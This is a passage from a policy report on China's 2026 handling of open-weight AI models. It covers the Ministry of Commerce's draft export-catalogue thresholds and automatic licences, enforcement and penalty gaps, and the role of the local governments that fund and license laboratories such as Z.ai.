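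| At least $350 billion against less than $40 billion | Capital spending on AI in 2025 by four American technology companies and by China's main cloud providers | Bank of America put the Chinese figure at $98 billion |
| $1.20 against $4.81 | Price per million tokens (pieces of text) of Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had equal scores on one index | Measures the price of API access, which a company can offer without publishing weights |

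Model counts vary a lot with the method. The Chinese government claimed 1,509 open releases by July 2025, more than four times Epoch AI's figure for the end of that year. Luong warns that some trackers count every tuned variant as a separate model.

Luong cites a rough estimate, attributed to a partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure also needs correcting, because Thorbecke's April column, as the Taipei Times printed it, gives the estimate as about 80% of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI. This excludes every start-up that relies on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

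These figures are strong evidence that Chinese open models are widely used. Nobody has separated demand for the largest models from demand for the small ones, so the figures are much less useful for estimating what Beijing would lose by withholding a particular flagship.

### An old slogan

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the Wall Street Journal and others misread Xi's speech. In *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, he explains that Xi's phrase 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), which comes from the 2017 plan, is a fixed political slogan. State media used it for cloud computing and data sets before ChatGPT, and the state news agency Xinhua used it for chip architecture in March 2026. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, Colville argues that the term is vague enough for officials to exclude frontier models from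 it if they need to.

The chair's statement from the Shanghai meeting called an open-source ecosystem important for spreading AI but asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. In 2025, Tang wrote in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", partly for national security.

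Colville is right that Xi promised nothing about the weights of flagship models, but a vague slogan from the top leader can still influence companies. Two days after the speech, Alibaba said Qwen 3.8 would be open, and Colville thinks Xi's words were the likely reason. If so, the effect did not last. Four months later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, and the company is not known to have suffered for it.

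Ministries have attached conditions to their support for open source. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and that China's standards body began to draft rules on how developers release and reuse open models. But officials had not used such conditions to close the industry by August, when Webster noted that observers had been predicting a forced closure since DeepSeek's R1 and that open releases had continued.

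Interests probably sustain the policy more than official statements do. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, lists five reasons for the openness: cheap training, prestige, damage to American laboratories' revenues, the state's ability to absorb research costs, and the hope of selling Chinese cloud services worldwide. It argues that a policy with several independent reasons behind it is more durable. However, cheap training and state money explain only how China can afford to give models away. The other three are motives, and they could weaken. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that once Chinese companies have nearly caught up, openness will last only as long as they find it useful.

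### Growth and control

Sheehan suggested on the ChinaTalk podcast that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident, an idea that comes from a history he wrote with his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) divides the years since 2017 into four eras. Until early 2020, the government invested heavily and regulated little because it thought China was behind. From 2020 to late 2022, it reasserted control over technology companies, including Ant and Didi. In the third era, after the release of ChatGPT, it loosened the rules and tried to catch up. The fourth era began with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

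Singer and Sheehan called this last era a crossroads because the two drivers of the cycle, technological confidence and the economy, favoured opposite policies. Confidence was rising while the economy was weak, which had not happened since 2017. Confidence alone would favour control, but a government that needs growth has reason to leave its most successful companies alone.

Confidence rose further in 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed this confidence in the new five-year plan, whereas five years earlier Chinese policymakers had mainly worried about falling too far behind. The October export draft fits a turn to control, since the government's concern about giving away "world-leading" models suggests it believes China has some. Yet Tang said in January that the gap with American models may not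 have narrowed at all, and American chip rules were still holding back Z.ai in November.

2026 looks most like the start of a control phase for the strongest models, while the growth phase continues for all others. The Chinese state has not treated any AI developer this year as it treated Ant or Didi. Moonshot and Tencent published the weights of their flagship models within five weeks of the October draft.

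The cycle is only a loose guide to future policy. China has gone from growth to control and back just once since 2017, which is very little evidence of a regular pattern. Controls also continued during the growth phases, as when the whole industry had to wait for approvals in 2023. And Beijing could restrict a model because it was dangerous, even if officials were confident about the industry as a whole.

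### The price of a restriction

These benefits give Beijing reasons not to restrict releases, but none of them would stop an order to withhold a model from working. The pro-openness policy is not binding, as the Ministry of Commerce was able to publish its draft three months after Xi's speech, and no court or legislature has stopped it since.

The harm from a restriction also depends on how Beijing designs it. The October draft would apparently leave API access open, so developers would keep some foreign income. But Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because people there didn't accept its API.

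Users who insist on open weights have few alternatives to Chinese models. This makes a short delay in releases less risky for Beijing, but a long one would give American or European developers time to release replacements.

The policy may still weaken control in practice by making officials hesitate. A ministry official who suspects a model is dangerous but can't prove it has to weigh that suspicion against the stated wishes of Xi and the State Council. He may want approval from his superiors before he offends a national champion. The weights stay offline while he waits if the company needs a licence to publish them, but if it can publish unless someone objects, they may be on Hugging Face before he gets an answer.

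## Export-control law as a means of stopping a release

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In October 2026 it proposed adding the weights of the largest and highest-ranked AI models to the list. A licence requirement would let officials stop a company from giving such weights to a particular foreign customer. It would be much less effective at stopping open publication, because the draft gives companies that publish their models a shortcut through the licensing process.

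### How the export catalogue works

The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export has two lists. Companies may not export anything on the prohibited list, and they need a licence for anything on the restricted list. They can export all other technology without a licence but must register the contract, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

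Under the Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM draws up the catalogue with other ministries, so it can add a technology without new legislation. It has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. The July 2025 revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added several methods for making lithium-ion batteries. ChinaTalk (2026) describes the recent catalogue as a toolbox of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. AI models fit that description only partly. China dominates the supply of open models, but foreign customers can buy stronger closed ones from American companies.

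China also has an Export Control Law, which covers technology with military uses. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) describes this law and the catalogue system as parallel systems that only partly overlap. The October draft, Announcement 48, belongs to the catalogue system.

Beijing used the catalogue in a dispute over software in 2020. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business to a US company. Beijing then added algorithms to the catalogue, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so ByteDance would need a licence to transfer the app's recommendation algorithm to a buyer. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, counts 23 new restricted items in the revision, including laser technology and the breeding of cashmere goats.

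The catalogue is well suited to blocking a sale like that one, which involves a long negotiation with a named buyer who won't pay for an algorithm that the seller can't legally deliver. It is less suited to stopping a laboratory from uploading weights for free, because there is no buyer to deter.

### From the summer meetings to the October draft

Over about a month in June and early July 2026, MOFCOM held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, which relays Reuters' account from three unnamed sources, adds that officials from the planning ministry took part and that the talks covered closed models, some open-weight models and models not yet released. Any limits might apply only to future models. The officials were also worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China.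 Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the consultations also included chip companies by 21 July.

At the May meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would only have to file basic, general-purpose open technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed or be open only within a tightly controlled circle.

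Huang Li, another scholar they cite, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find weaknesses in computer systems or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

Like Chen's scheme, the October draft combines bans, licences and free exports. But Chen wanted a security assessment before a frontier model became open, whereas the draft would let the company publish it under an automatic licence. The draft is also further from Huang's list than its security language suggests. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the announcement, lists no AI entry about biological or chemical weapons. The draft does ban exports of certain laboratory methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but that entry covers the methods themselves, not a language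 model that explains them.

In official answers to the press, published in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM called the draft revision routine and said it had listened to the main companies beforehand. The companies with the most to lose therefore had a chance to argue for lenient treatment of open models. The draft does treat open models leniently, but MOFCOM has not said whether the companies asked for this.

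### What the AI entries cover

Six of the 23 AI entries are bans, and the other 17 would require a licence. Many cover technologies that have little to do with publishing a model: AI and memory chip design, software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, identifying people by voice, translation between Chinese and minority languages, and tools for detecting AI-made media.

Two of the bans concern hacking and sensitive systems. One covers AI that generates malicious code, adapts to get past defences or automatically produces variants that security software can't recognise. That ban applies to technology that meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The other covers high-performance AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for use in those areas.

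AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence instead. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that this technology also has defensive uses. AI agents would also need a licence if their ability to plan tasks, use tools or coordinate with other agents exceeds set levels.

It is unclear how these entries apply to a general-purpose model. Kimi K3.1 Pro solves most of the problems on Moonshot's own cybersecurity test, but Moonshot sells it for all kinds of work. The law firm thinks a system's category may depend on whether it is specifically or mainly meant for sensitive settings. If so, an ordinary flagship model would escape the ban. An official who wanted to stop one could still argue that its ability to write malicious code puts it on the prohibited list, which would rule out the automatic licence because that is only available for restricted technology. A company can reduce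 that risk by weakening the model's hacking skills before release, as several did this autumn.

### The three thresholds for large models

The entry that matters most for open releases covers the "core technology" of large models, including their weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture, and methods for training or running them more efficiently. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions.

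**Training compute of at least 10^26 operations.** Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train the model. The 10^26 figure also appeared in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's SB 53. No Chinese model was known to have reached it by 20 October 2026. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

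Part of the reason is the way Chinese laboratories design their models. A rough formula for training compute is 

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many Chinese models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the network for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion weights but uses about 95 billion at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, a figure chosen here for illustration, the formula gives

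6 × (95 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

Alibaba would have to train the same model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so the compute test is unlikely to cover a Chinese model soon.

**The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.** Parameters here are the model's weights, and all of them count, including those it doesn't use for a given token, so the test suits Chinese designs better. According to Epoch AI, four Chinese models had reached this size by 20 October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached it too. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi all had models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to pass 2 trillion.

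The draft also covers models at the "global leading level", which it defines as a top-ten place in public rankings from mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad. The rankings can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. Akin reads the draft as requiring a model to be in the top ten at the time of export.

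This condition is the broadest and vaguest of the three. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree because they use different tests. A small model could qualify by leading in one narrow skill, and an older one could qualify because many people still use it. A company ranked tenth on one list and fourteenth on another could not be sure whether it needed a licence. This uncertainty gives officials some freedom, since they could cite almost any list on which the model does well.

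The time of export also matters, because a model published on its launch day may not appear on any ranking yet. If a company first sells API access for two weeks, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, testers have time to rank the model before the weights go online. If officials read the condition literally, they would have more control over a company that waits than over one that publishes immediately.

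### Models trained on core or important data

Separate entries cover models trained on certain Chinese data and then used to provide services. A company could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. It would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", which the internet regulator broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

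Published accounts differ on whether these rules apply separately from the thresholds. The Straits Times describes a restriction on models that are trained on important data and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats important data and the thresholds as separate grounds for control, and Akin also lists the two separately.

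Shivam and Akin are right, judging by Jincheng Tongda & Neal's account of the draft's annex. The annex provides two exceptions for models trained on important data. The first applies if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total, hasn't substantially improved the model's ability to research core technologies in the field, and doesn't reappear in the model's output. The company must also have taken the necessary security measures. The second applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The firm points out that a model covered by either exception may still need a licence under the entry for large models' core technology, so important data can't be a condition of the same test.

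A company therefore can't avoid the 2-trillion limit by keeping sensitive data out of its training. A model with only 7 billion parameters could also need a licence if a company trained it on restricted industrial data, for example. This rule applies even if the original data stays in China. It may matter most for specialised models built for hospitals, factories or government offices, because their value often comes from data that isn't public.

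### Exemptions and automatic licences

The draft exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. This exemption appears both in MOFCOM's answers and in the announcement reported by IT之家's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》，增列部分人工智能、生物医药、光伏技术* (2026). Nobody would therefore need a licence to pass on the weights of Kimi K3, which have been on Hugging Face since July. The exemption would probably not cover a new model that a company makes by further training K3, because the new weights are not yet public.

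MOFCOM confirmed in its answers that the proposed controls don't cover APIs, websites, apps or software sold as an online service, because the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The ministry also excluded "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, but didn't define them. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the rules for drugs, which control certain reusable technologies more tightly than the products and services that companies build on them.

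Companies could use an "automatic licence" for some exports of restricted AI technology. The eligible cases include open-sourcing AI technology, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. MOFCOM said the licence would largely achieve 即报即出, meaning an export can go ahead as soon as the company reports it. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes these in English as exports that can "proceed upon registration".

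| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app run from China | No export licence |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| New open release of the weights | Automatic licence possible |
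| Weights delivered to a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Under the last two rows, a company that wanted to give its weights to one foreign bank would need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse, but it could apply for an automatic licence if it gave them to everyone, including that bank. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect China's open-source industry, but very little sense if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

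### Three examples

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, using well under 10^26 operations and no core or important data. The model doesn't fall under the entries on hacking tools or agents, and it isn't in the top ten of any relevant ranking. The laboratory could publish the weights or deliver them to a foreign customer without a licence. If officials came to regard the model as dangerous, the thresholds would give them no basis for stopping its release.

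Suppose the same model reaches ninth place on a respected coding leaderboard before the laboratory publishes the weights. Its core technology becomes restricted, although the model itself has not changed. The laboratory could still sell API access. It would need an ordinary licence to install the model on a foreign customer's servers, but could seek an automatic licence to publish the weights. If it had published them a week earlier, before the model entered the top ten, they would already be in the public domain and outside the controls.

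The last model has 2.4 trillion parameters and would be restricted regardless of its rank, so timing the release around a leaderboard would not help. The laboratory could still publish the weights under the automatic licence, or publish them before the final catalogue takes effect. In the second case, this version would presumably stay exempt as public technology, but the laboratory would need a licence for a later version of the same size.

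In the second and third cases, whether the state can stop the release depends on whether MOFCOM can refuse an automatic licence.

### Can officials refuse an automatic licence?

MOFCOM has not answered this question in public. The phrase 即报即出 suggests that the company reports and then publishes, with little or no time for a substantive review. Chinese law has long used automatic licences for some goods, mainly to monitor trade. The previous version of the Foreign Trade Law required officials to grant one to any trader who applied before going through customs.

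If the same rule applied to open models, MOFCOM would learn about a release shortly before it happened but would have no power under the catalogue to stop it. But the licences for goods covered products that companies were free to trade, whereas these models would be on a list of restricted technology, so the ministry might keep the right to refuse, or to move a suspicious case into the ordinary procedure. Akin notes that officials haven't released all the details of the simplified measures.

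If the final rules don't define open-sourcing, MOFCOM might also argue that a release it disliked doesn't qualify. Several recent licences, including Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro, have commercial conditions, and many people would say that a model with such conditions isn't open source. But this argument would be an odd way to handle a security risk, and the company could respond by choosing a more permissive licence.

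A licence that officials can't refuse could still be useful to them, because the company would have to identify itself and describe what it was about to export. That might give another part of the state time to stop the release by other means, if the company had to report early enough.

### Ways around the rule

A company that doesn't want to apply could try to design a model that stays below the thresholds. The size limit is easy to avoid because, as ChinaTalk points out, the number of parameters is a design choice, so a laboratory could build a model with 1.9 trillion. It would probably give up little ability, since a model's quality also depends on its data and training. The ranking condition is hard to avoid for the models that Beijing is most likely to care about, because a good model of that size could easily end up in a top ten, and laboratories want high rankings to attract customers.

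Few companies may bother to shrink their models while automatic licences are easy to get. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. Smaller models would be more attractive if licences were slow or uncertain.

The draft also gives companies a reason to publish before the final catalogue takes effect, as ChinaTalk noted soon after the announcement. So far there is little evidence of a rush. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the comment period would fit one, but the company had been just as quick with K3 in July. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max. Companies that expect an automatic licence also have little reason to hurry.

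Enforcement is a further problem. MOFCOM says that exporters of controlled solar technology must show their licence when they deal with customs, banks, tax offices and foreign-exchange officials, any of which can notice if it is missing. An upload to Hugging Face passes through none of them, so the state has to find out some other way.

The public-domain exemption makes the rule harder to enforce after an unlicensed upload. The laboratory would presumably have broken the rule by publishing the weights, but anyone who shared them later could argue that they were already public. The descriptions of the draft by the ministry and the law firms leave unclear whether the exemption covers technology that became public unlawfully.

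### Penalties

The Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export set the main penalties for breaking the catalogue rules. Anyone who exports prohibited technology, or restricted technology without a licence, can be prosecuted for crimes such as smuggling, illegal business operations or leaking state secrets. In less serious cases, MOFCOM can give a warning, confiscate the illegal gains and impose a fine of one to five times those gains. It can also revoke the exporter's permission to trade abroad.

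Fines based on the exporter's gain are poorly suited to free releases, because the company earns nothing from the download itself. A fine of one to five times the gain could be close to zero unless officials also counted later income from the release. The separate Export Control Law provides for fines of at least 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) even when the exporter made no money, but Announcement 48 would not put models under that law. Either amount would be small for a company like DeepSeek. The threat of prosecution is a much stronger deterrent, especially for founders and senior staff who live in China.

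At the summer meetings, officials discussed making it an offence, possibly a criminal one, to leak or steal AI technology. The offence would be aimed at people who take weights without permission, and it might not apply to a company that publishes its own model. The October draft does not create this offence.

### The draft in late November 2026

The comment period ended on 15 November, and Akin still described the catalogue entries as proposals five days later. No final catalogue is known to have appeared by late November. Only the interim duty to register exports was in force, so the thresholds, bans and promised automatic licences had not yet taken effect.

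MOFCOM could make the rules much stricter without rewriting the technical entries. If it removed open-sourcing from the cases that qualify for an automatic licence, every new open release above the thresholds would need an ordinary licence. It could also keep the automatic licence but require a security assessment first, which would bring the final rules close to what Chen proposed in May.

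## Local governments that fund, own and license the laboratories

A Chinese company that wants to export restricted technology applies for a licence from its provincial government, not from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). Some local governments also own shares in AI laboratories. If the central government wanted a model's weights withheld, it could therefore have to rely on officials who would prefer to allow the release. How far they would resist depends on what they stand to lose and how clearly the central government gives the order.

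### How an order can weaken on its way down

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects, the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described a system in which ministries and provinces constantly bargain with each other. Scholars now call this "fragmented authoritarianism". It arises partly because a province has the same rank as a ministry, so MOFCOM can't give orders to the governor of Zhejiang. It has to persuade him or get the State Council or the Communist Party leadership to back it.

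A provincial department of commerce also has two superiors. MOFCOM guides its professional work, but the provincial government funds it and controls the careers of its senior officials. If the two disagree, those officials have good reason to follow the province.

Provincial leaders in turn depend on their superiors for promotion. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that from 1979 to 1995, provincial leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted. But later research by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found that for the party's elite, personal connections and tax collection mattered and growth did not. In 2013 the party told its personnel departments to stop ranking officials by economic output alone. A successful AI company is useful to a mayor under any of these criteria because it brings investment and attention from national leaders.

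The same system can make officials cautious. Some targets, such as preventing serious unrest, work as vetoes, so one major failure cancels out good results elsewhere. If the party treated the release of a dangerous model as that kind of failure, an official would risk far more by approving it than he could gain from the company's success.

### What cities put in, and what they want back

Local governments were investing in technology companies long before the current AI boom. According to Singer and Sheehan, China created its first government venture capital funds in 2005 and added an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. These funds were more geographically spread out than private ones, which were concentrated on the coast, so inland cities could compete for AI companies too.

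Many cities also give companies computing vouchers, which pay part of the bill for renting AI chips. Hangzhou announced in 2024 that it would offer up to 250 million yuan of vouchers a year, and Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year for training models. In July 2025 Shanghai promised 600 million yuan in computing vouchers, plus smaller amounts for buying models and data.

These sums help small companies more than the leading laboratories. Shenzhen's annual budget for training vouchers is about a tenth of what Z.ai lost in 2025. A city has to buy shares to make a significant difference to a company of that size.

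Cities usually want something local in return for their investment. When two Shanghai state investors invested in Z.ai in July 2025, the deal included a plan to build AI infrastructure in the city, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. Chengdu's high-tech zone hoped its investment in Z.ai would produce the first major AI model in Sichuan province. Neither aim requires Z.ai to publish weights for foreigners, since a laboratory that keeps its best model private can still bring a city a data centre and jobs.

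### Z.ai and its five cities

Z.ai, which listed its shares under its older name, Zhipu, is the best-documented case. In about four months of 2025 it took money from investors linked to five cities:

| Month in 2025 | Local state investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March | Funds belonging to Hangzhou and its Shangcheng district, among others | More than 1 billion yuan |
| March | Zhuhai's Huafa Group | 500 million yuan |
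| March | Chengdu High-Tech Zone | 300 million yuan |
| April | The city of Beijing's AI industry fund | 200 million yuan |
| July | Shanghai's Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group | 1 billion yuan |

The first four amounts appear in Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*, and the last in DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025). They total about 3 billion yuan, or $420 million.

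A Hangzhou city fund with registered capital of 10 billion yuan invested in Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025). zhangxinyue reports that this was the first time Hangzhou had used state money to buy a stake in a major model developer.

None of these investments gave a city control of Z.ai. The company was worth about 20 billion yuan in March 2025, so 1 billion yuan would have bought roughly 5% of it, and later share sales would have reduced that stake. The city of Beijing has more than one holding in the company. Digitimes lists both the AI fund and a development company from Zhongguancun, the capital's technology district, among the shareholders.

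Governments are also customers of the laboratories. In its draft listing document, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange, Z.ai counts public bodies among its more than 8,000 institutional clients and describes a model that helps cities manage bus traffic. It also presents its open-source strategy to investors as a strength and reports over 45 million downloads of its open models.

### What a blocked release would cost them

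If the central government told Z.ai not to publish the weights of its next flagship model, the cities would lose little tax. Z.ai lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026), and a company that loses money pays little or no tax on profits. Z.ai could also keep selling the model to Chinese customers, online or installed on their own machines.

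The value of the shares is a bigger worry. Z.ai's Hong Kong listing in January 2026 valued it at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Caixin's figures imply a price of about HK$116 a share. In July the company offered new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). That is about 14 times the listing price and values the company at more than HK$700 billion.

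If news of a blocked release cut the share price by 10% from that level, a fund with 4% of the company would lose about HK$2.8 billion on paper, more than twice the 1 billion yuan that Shanghai invested. Both percentages are illustrative. The funds probably couldn't sell before such news, because Chinese company law bars shareholders from selling pre-listing shares for a year after a company goes public.

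Z.ai also needs more money. In June 2026 it planned to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing, in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). A public dispute with the central government could deter investors. But the planned listing also gives the central government leverage over the company and its local backers, because national regulators must approve it.

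Prestige also gives local governments a reason to favour open releases. An article on the Beijing municipal government's website, *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), presents Z.ai's Hong Kong listing as a success for the city and puts its presence in open-source communities first among the advantages of Chinese model developers. Officials who have boasted about open models would be embarrassed if the best one were withheld.

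Still, investors might not mind if Z.ai released fewer open-weight models. Customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to it, so keeping the weights private could increase revenue. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November without releasing its weights. Its local shareholders have much more reason to oppose a punishment that threatens the company than an order to keep one model's weights private.

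MiniMax, a Shanghai laboratory that listed in Hong Kong a day after Z.ai, depends more on private backers such as Alibaba and the game company miHoYo. It made more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. The Shanghai government's main interest in the company is probably its foreign sales, which come largely from apps and API access that the October draft would not restrict.

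### Which government issues the licence

MOFCOM is responsible for technology exports nationwide, but under the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, it delegates authority to provincial departments, which handle them locally. The 2009 Measures on prohibited and restricted technology exports, issued by MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), set out the detailed procedure.

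An ordinary licence takes two applications:

1. The company applies to the commerce department of the province where it is based.
2. Within five working days, that department passes the papers to the provincial science department, which has 15 working days to have experts review the technology. The science department also files the result with MOST.
3. The commerce department reviews the trade side and decides within 30 working days of the original application. If it approves, it issues a letter of intent, valid for three years.
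4. The company may now negotiate seriously with its foreign customer. Once they have signed a contract, it applies to the commerce department again.
5. The department checks that the contract is genuine and decides within 15 working days whether to issue the licence.

The two decisions can take up to 45 working days, about nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. The provincial experts must consider whether the export would endanger national security and whether it fits national science and industrial policy. The trade review covers whether the export would help foreign trade and economic growth. A province that wants to approve an application can therefore find grounds in the rules.

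Provinces must report each year's approvals to MOFCOM by 31 January of the next year. MOFCOM can find out sooner, because the company has to enter the contract in the ministry's online system before it collects the licence. Both ministries can also inspect the provinces' work. They therefore have ways to catch a careless approval, but the procedure doesn't require them to agree to it beforehand.

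The 2009 Measures are still in use. China Justice Observer's *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (2009)* lists them as valid. When MOFCOM announced new controls on battery technology in July 2025, it told companies to follow the Measures, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025).

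Because the province decides, the conflict of interest is sharper in some places than in others:

| Developer | Home city | Government that would review an ordinary licence |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, Moonshot | Beijing | City of Beijing |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | City of Shanghai |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Hangzhou | Zhejiang province |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Guangdong province |

Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, so their municipal governments can both invest in a laboratory and decide on its export licence. The city of Beijing is in this position with Z.ai. Hangzhou and Shenzhen can lobby their provinces but can't issue the licence. Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai provided most of Z.ai's 2025 funding, but they couldn't approve an export by its parent company because the parent is based in Beijing. A subsidiary elsewhere might be able to apply to its own province if it owned the technology.

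### What Announcement 48 changes

The October announcement already gives MOFCOM a more direct role. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies on the ministry's online platform, and the notice doesn't mention provincial departments. Public comments go to MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control. In the answers published by 凤凰网, the ministry said registration would help it understand demand for exports and guard against risks.

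This is only limited evidence of who will make the decisions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is separate from a licence. Local officials can also decide applications filed on a central website. Under Guangdong's guide to restricted technology trade, companies that want to import such technology apply through the same MOFCOM platform, but the provincial commerce department reviews the application and decides.

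The announcement proposes to change the list of controlled technologies, not the 2009 licensing procedure. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new list as a proposal on 3 December. If MOFCOM adopted the list and changed nothing else, provinces would handle ordinary licences for large models.

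But an open release doesn't fit that procedure, because it has no foreign buyer to negotiate with and no contract for the commerce department to check. MOFCOM will have to write new steps for the automatic licence it has promised for open-sourcing, and it can decide at that point who handles applications. It could process them itself, or let the provinces accept the forms and send difficult cases to Beijing.

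Taking the decision away from the provinces would be legally simple. Their authority comes from the ministry, and MOFCOM and MOST could amend the 2009 Measures without the legislature's approval. Finding people to judge the models would be harder, because the ministry doesn't test them itself.

### A steel plant and Bitcoin mines

Local officials have defied central controls on industry before. In 2003 a private company called Tieben began building a steel plant in Changzhou, in Jiangsu province, with a planned capacity of more than 8 million tonnes a year. A project of that size needed the central government's approval, but local authorities split it into 22 smaller projects and approved those themselves. The State Council stopped the construction in spring 2004, the police detained Tieben's founder, and the party disciplined several officials.

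Chinese provinces moved much faster against Bitcoin mining, in which computers use large amounts of electricity to earn digital currency. On 21 May 2021, a State Council committee called for a crackdown, citing financial risks. Inner Mongolia published draft measures within days. Sichuan had profited from selling spare hydroelectric power to miners, but on 18 June it told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July. By September it was back above a fifth, because some miners were operating in secret.

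Both provinces had money at stake, so local interests alone can't explain the difference. One reason may be that the Bitcoin order was clear, public and aimed at everyone, whereas the Jiangsu officials only had to get one project through an approval system they partly ran. Licensing AI models would be more like the Jiangsu case, while an explicit State Council order to stop a particular release would be closer to the Bitcoin one.

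Neither precedent is fully reassuring for a government trying to control model weights. In Changzhou, the central government had months to notice the building site before the plant could make much steel. It would not have that time if a province wrongly let a laboratory publish its weights. In Sichuan, officials could enforce the order by cutting off the power, but to stop an upload they would have to send someone to the laboratory.

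### The state as a shareholder

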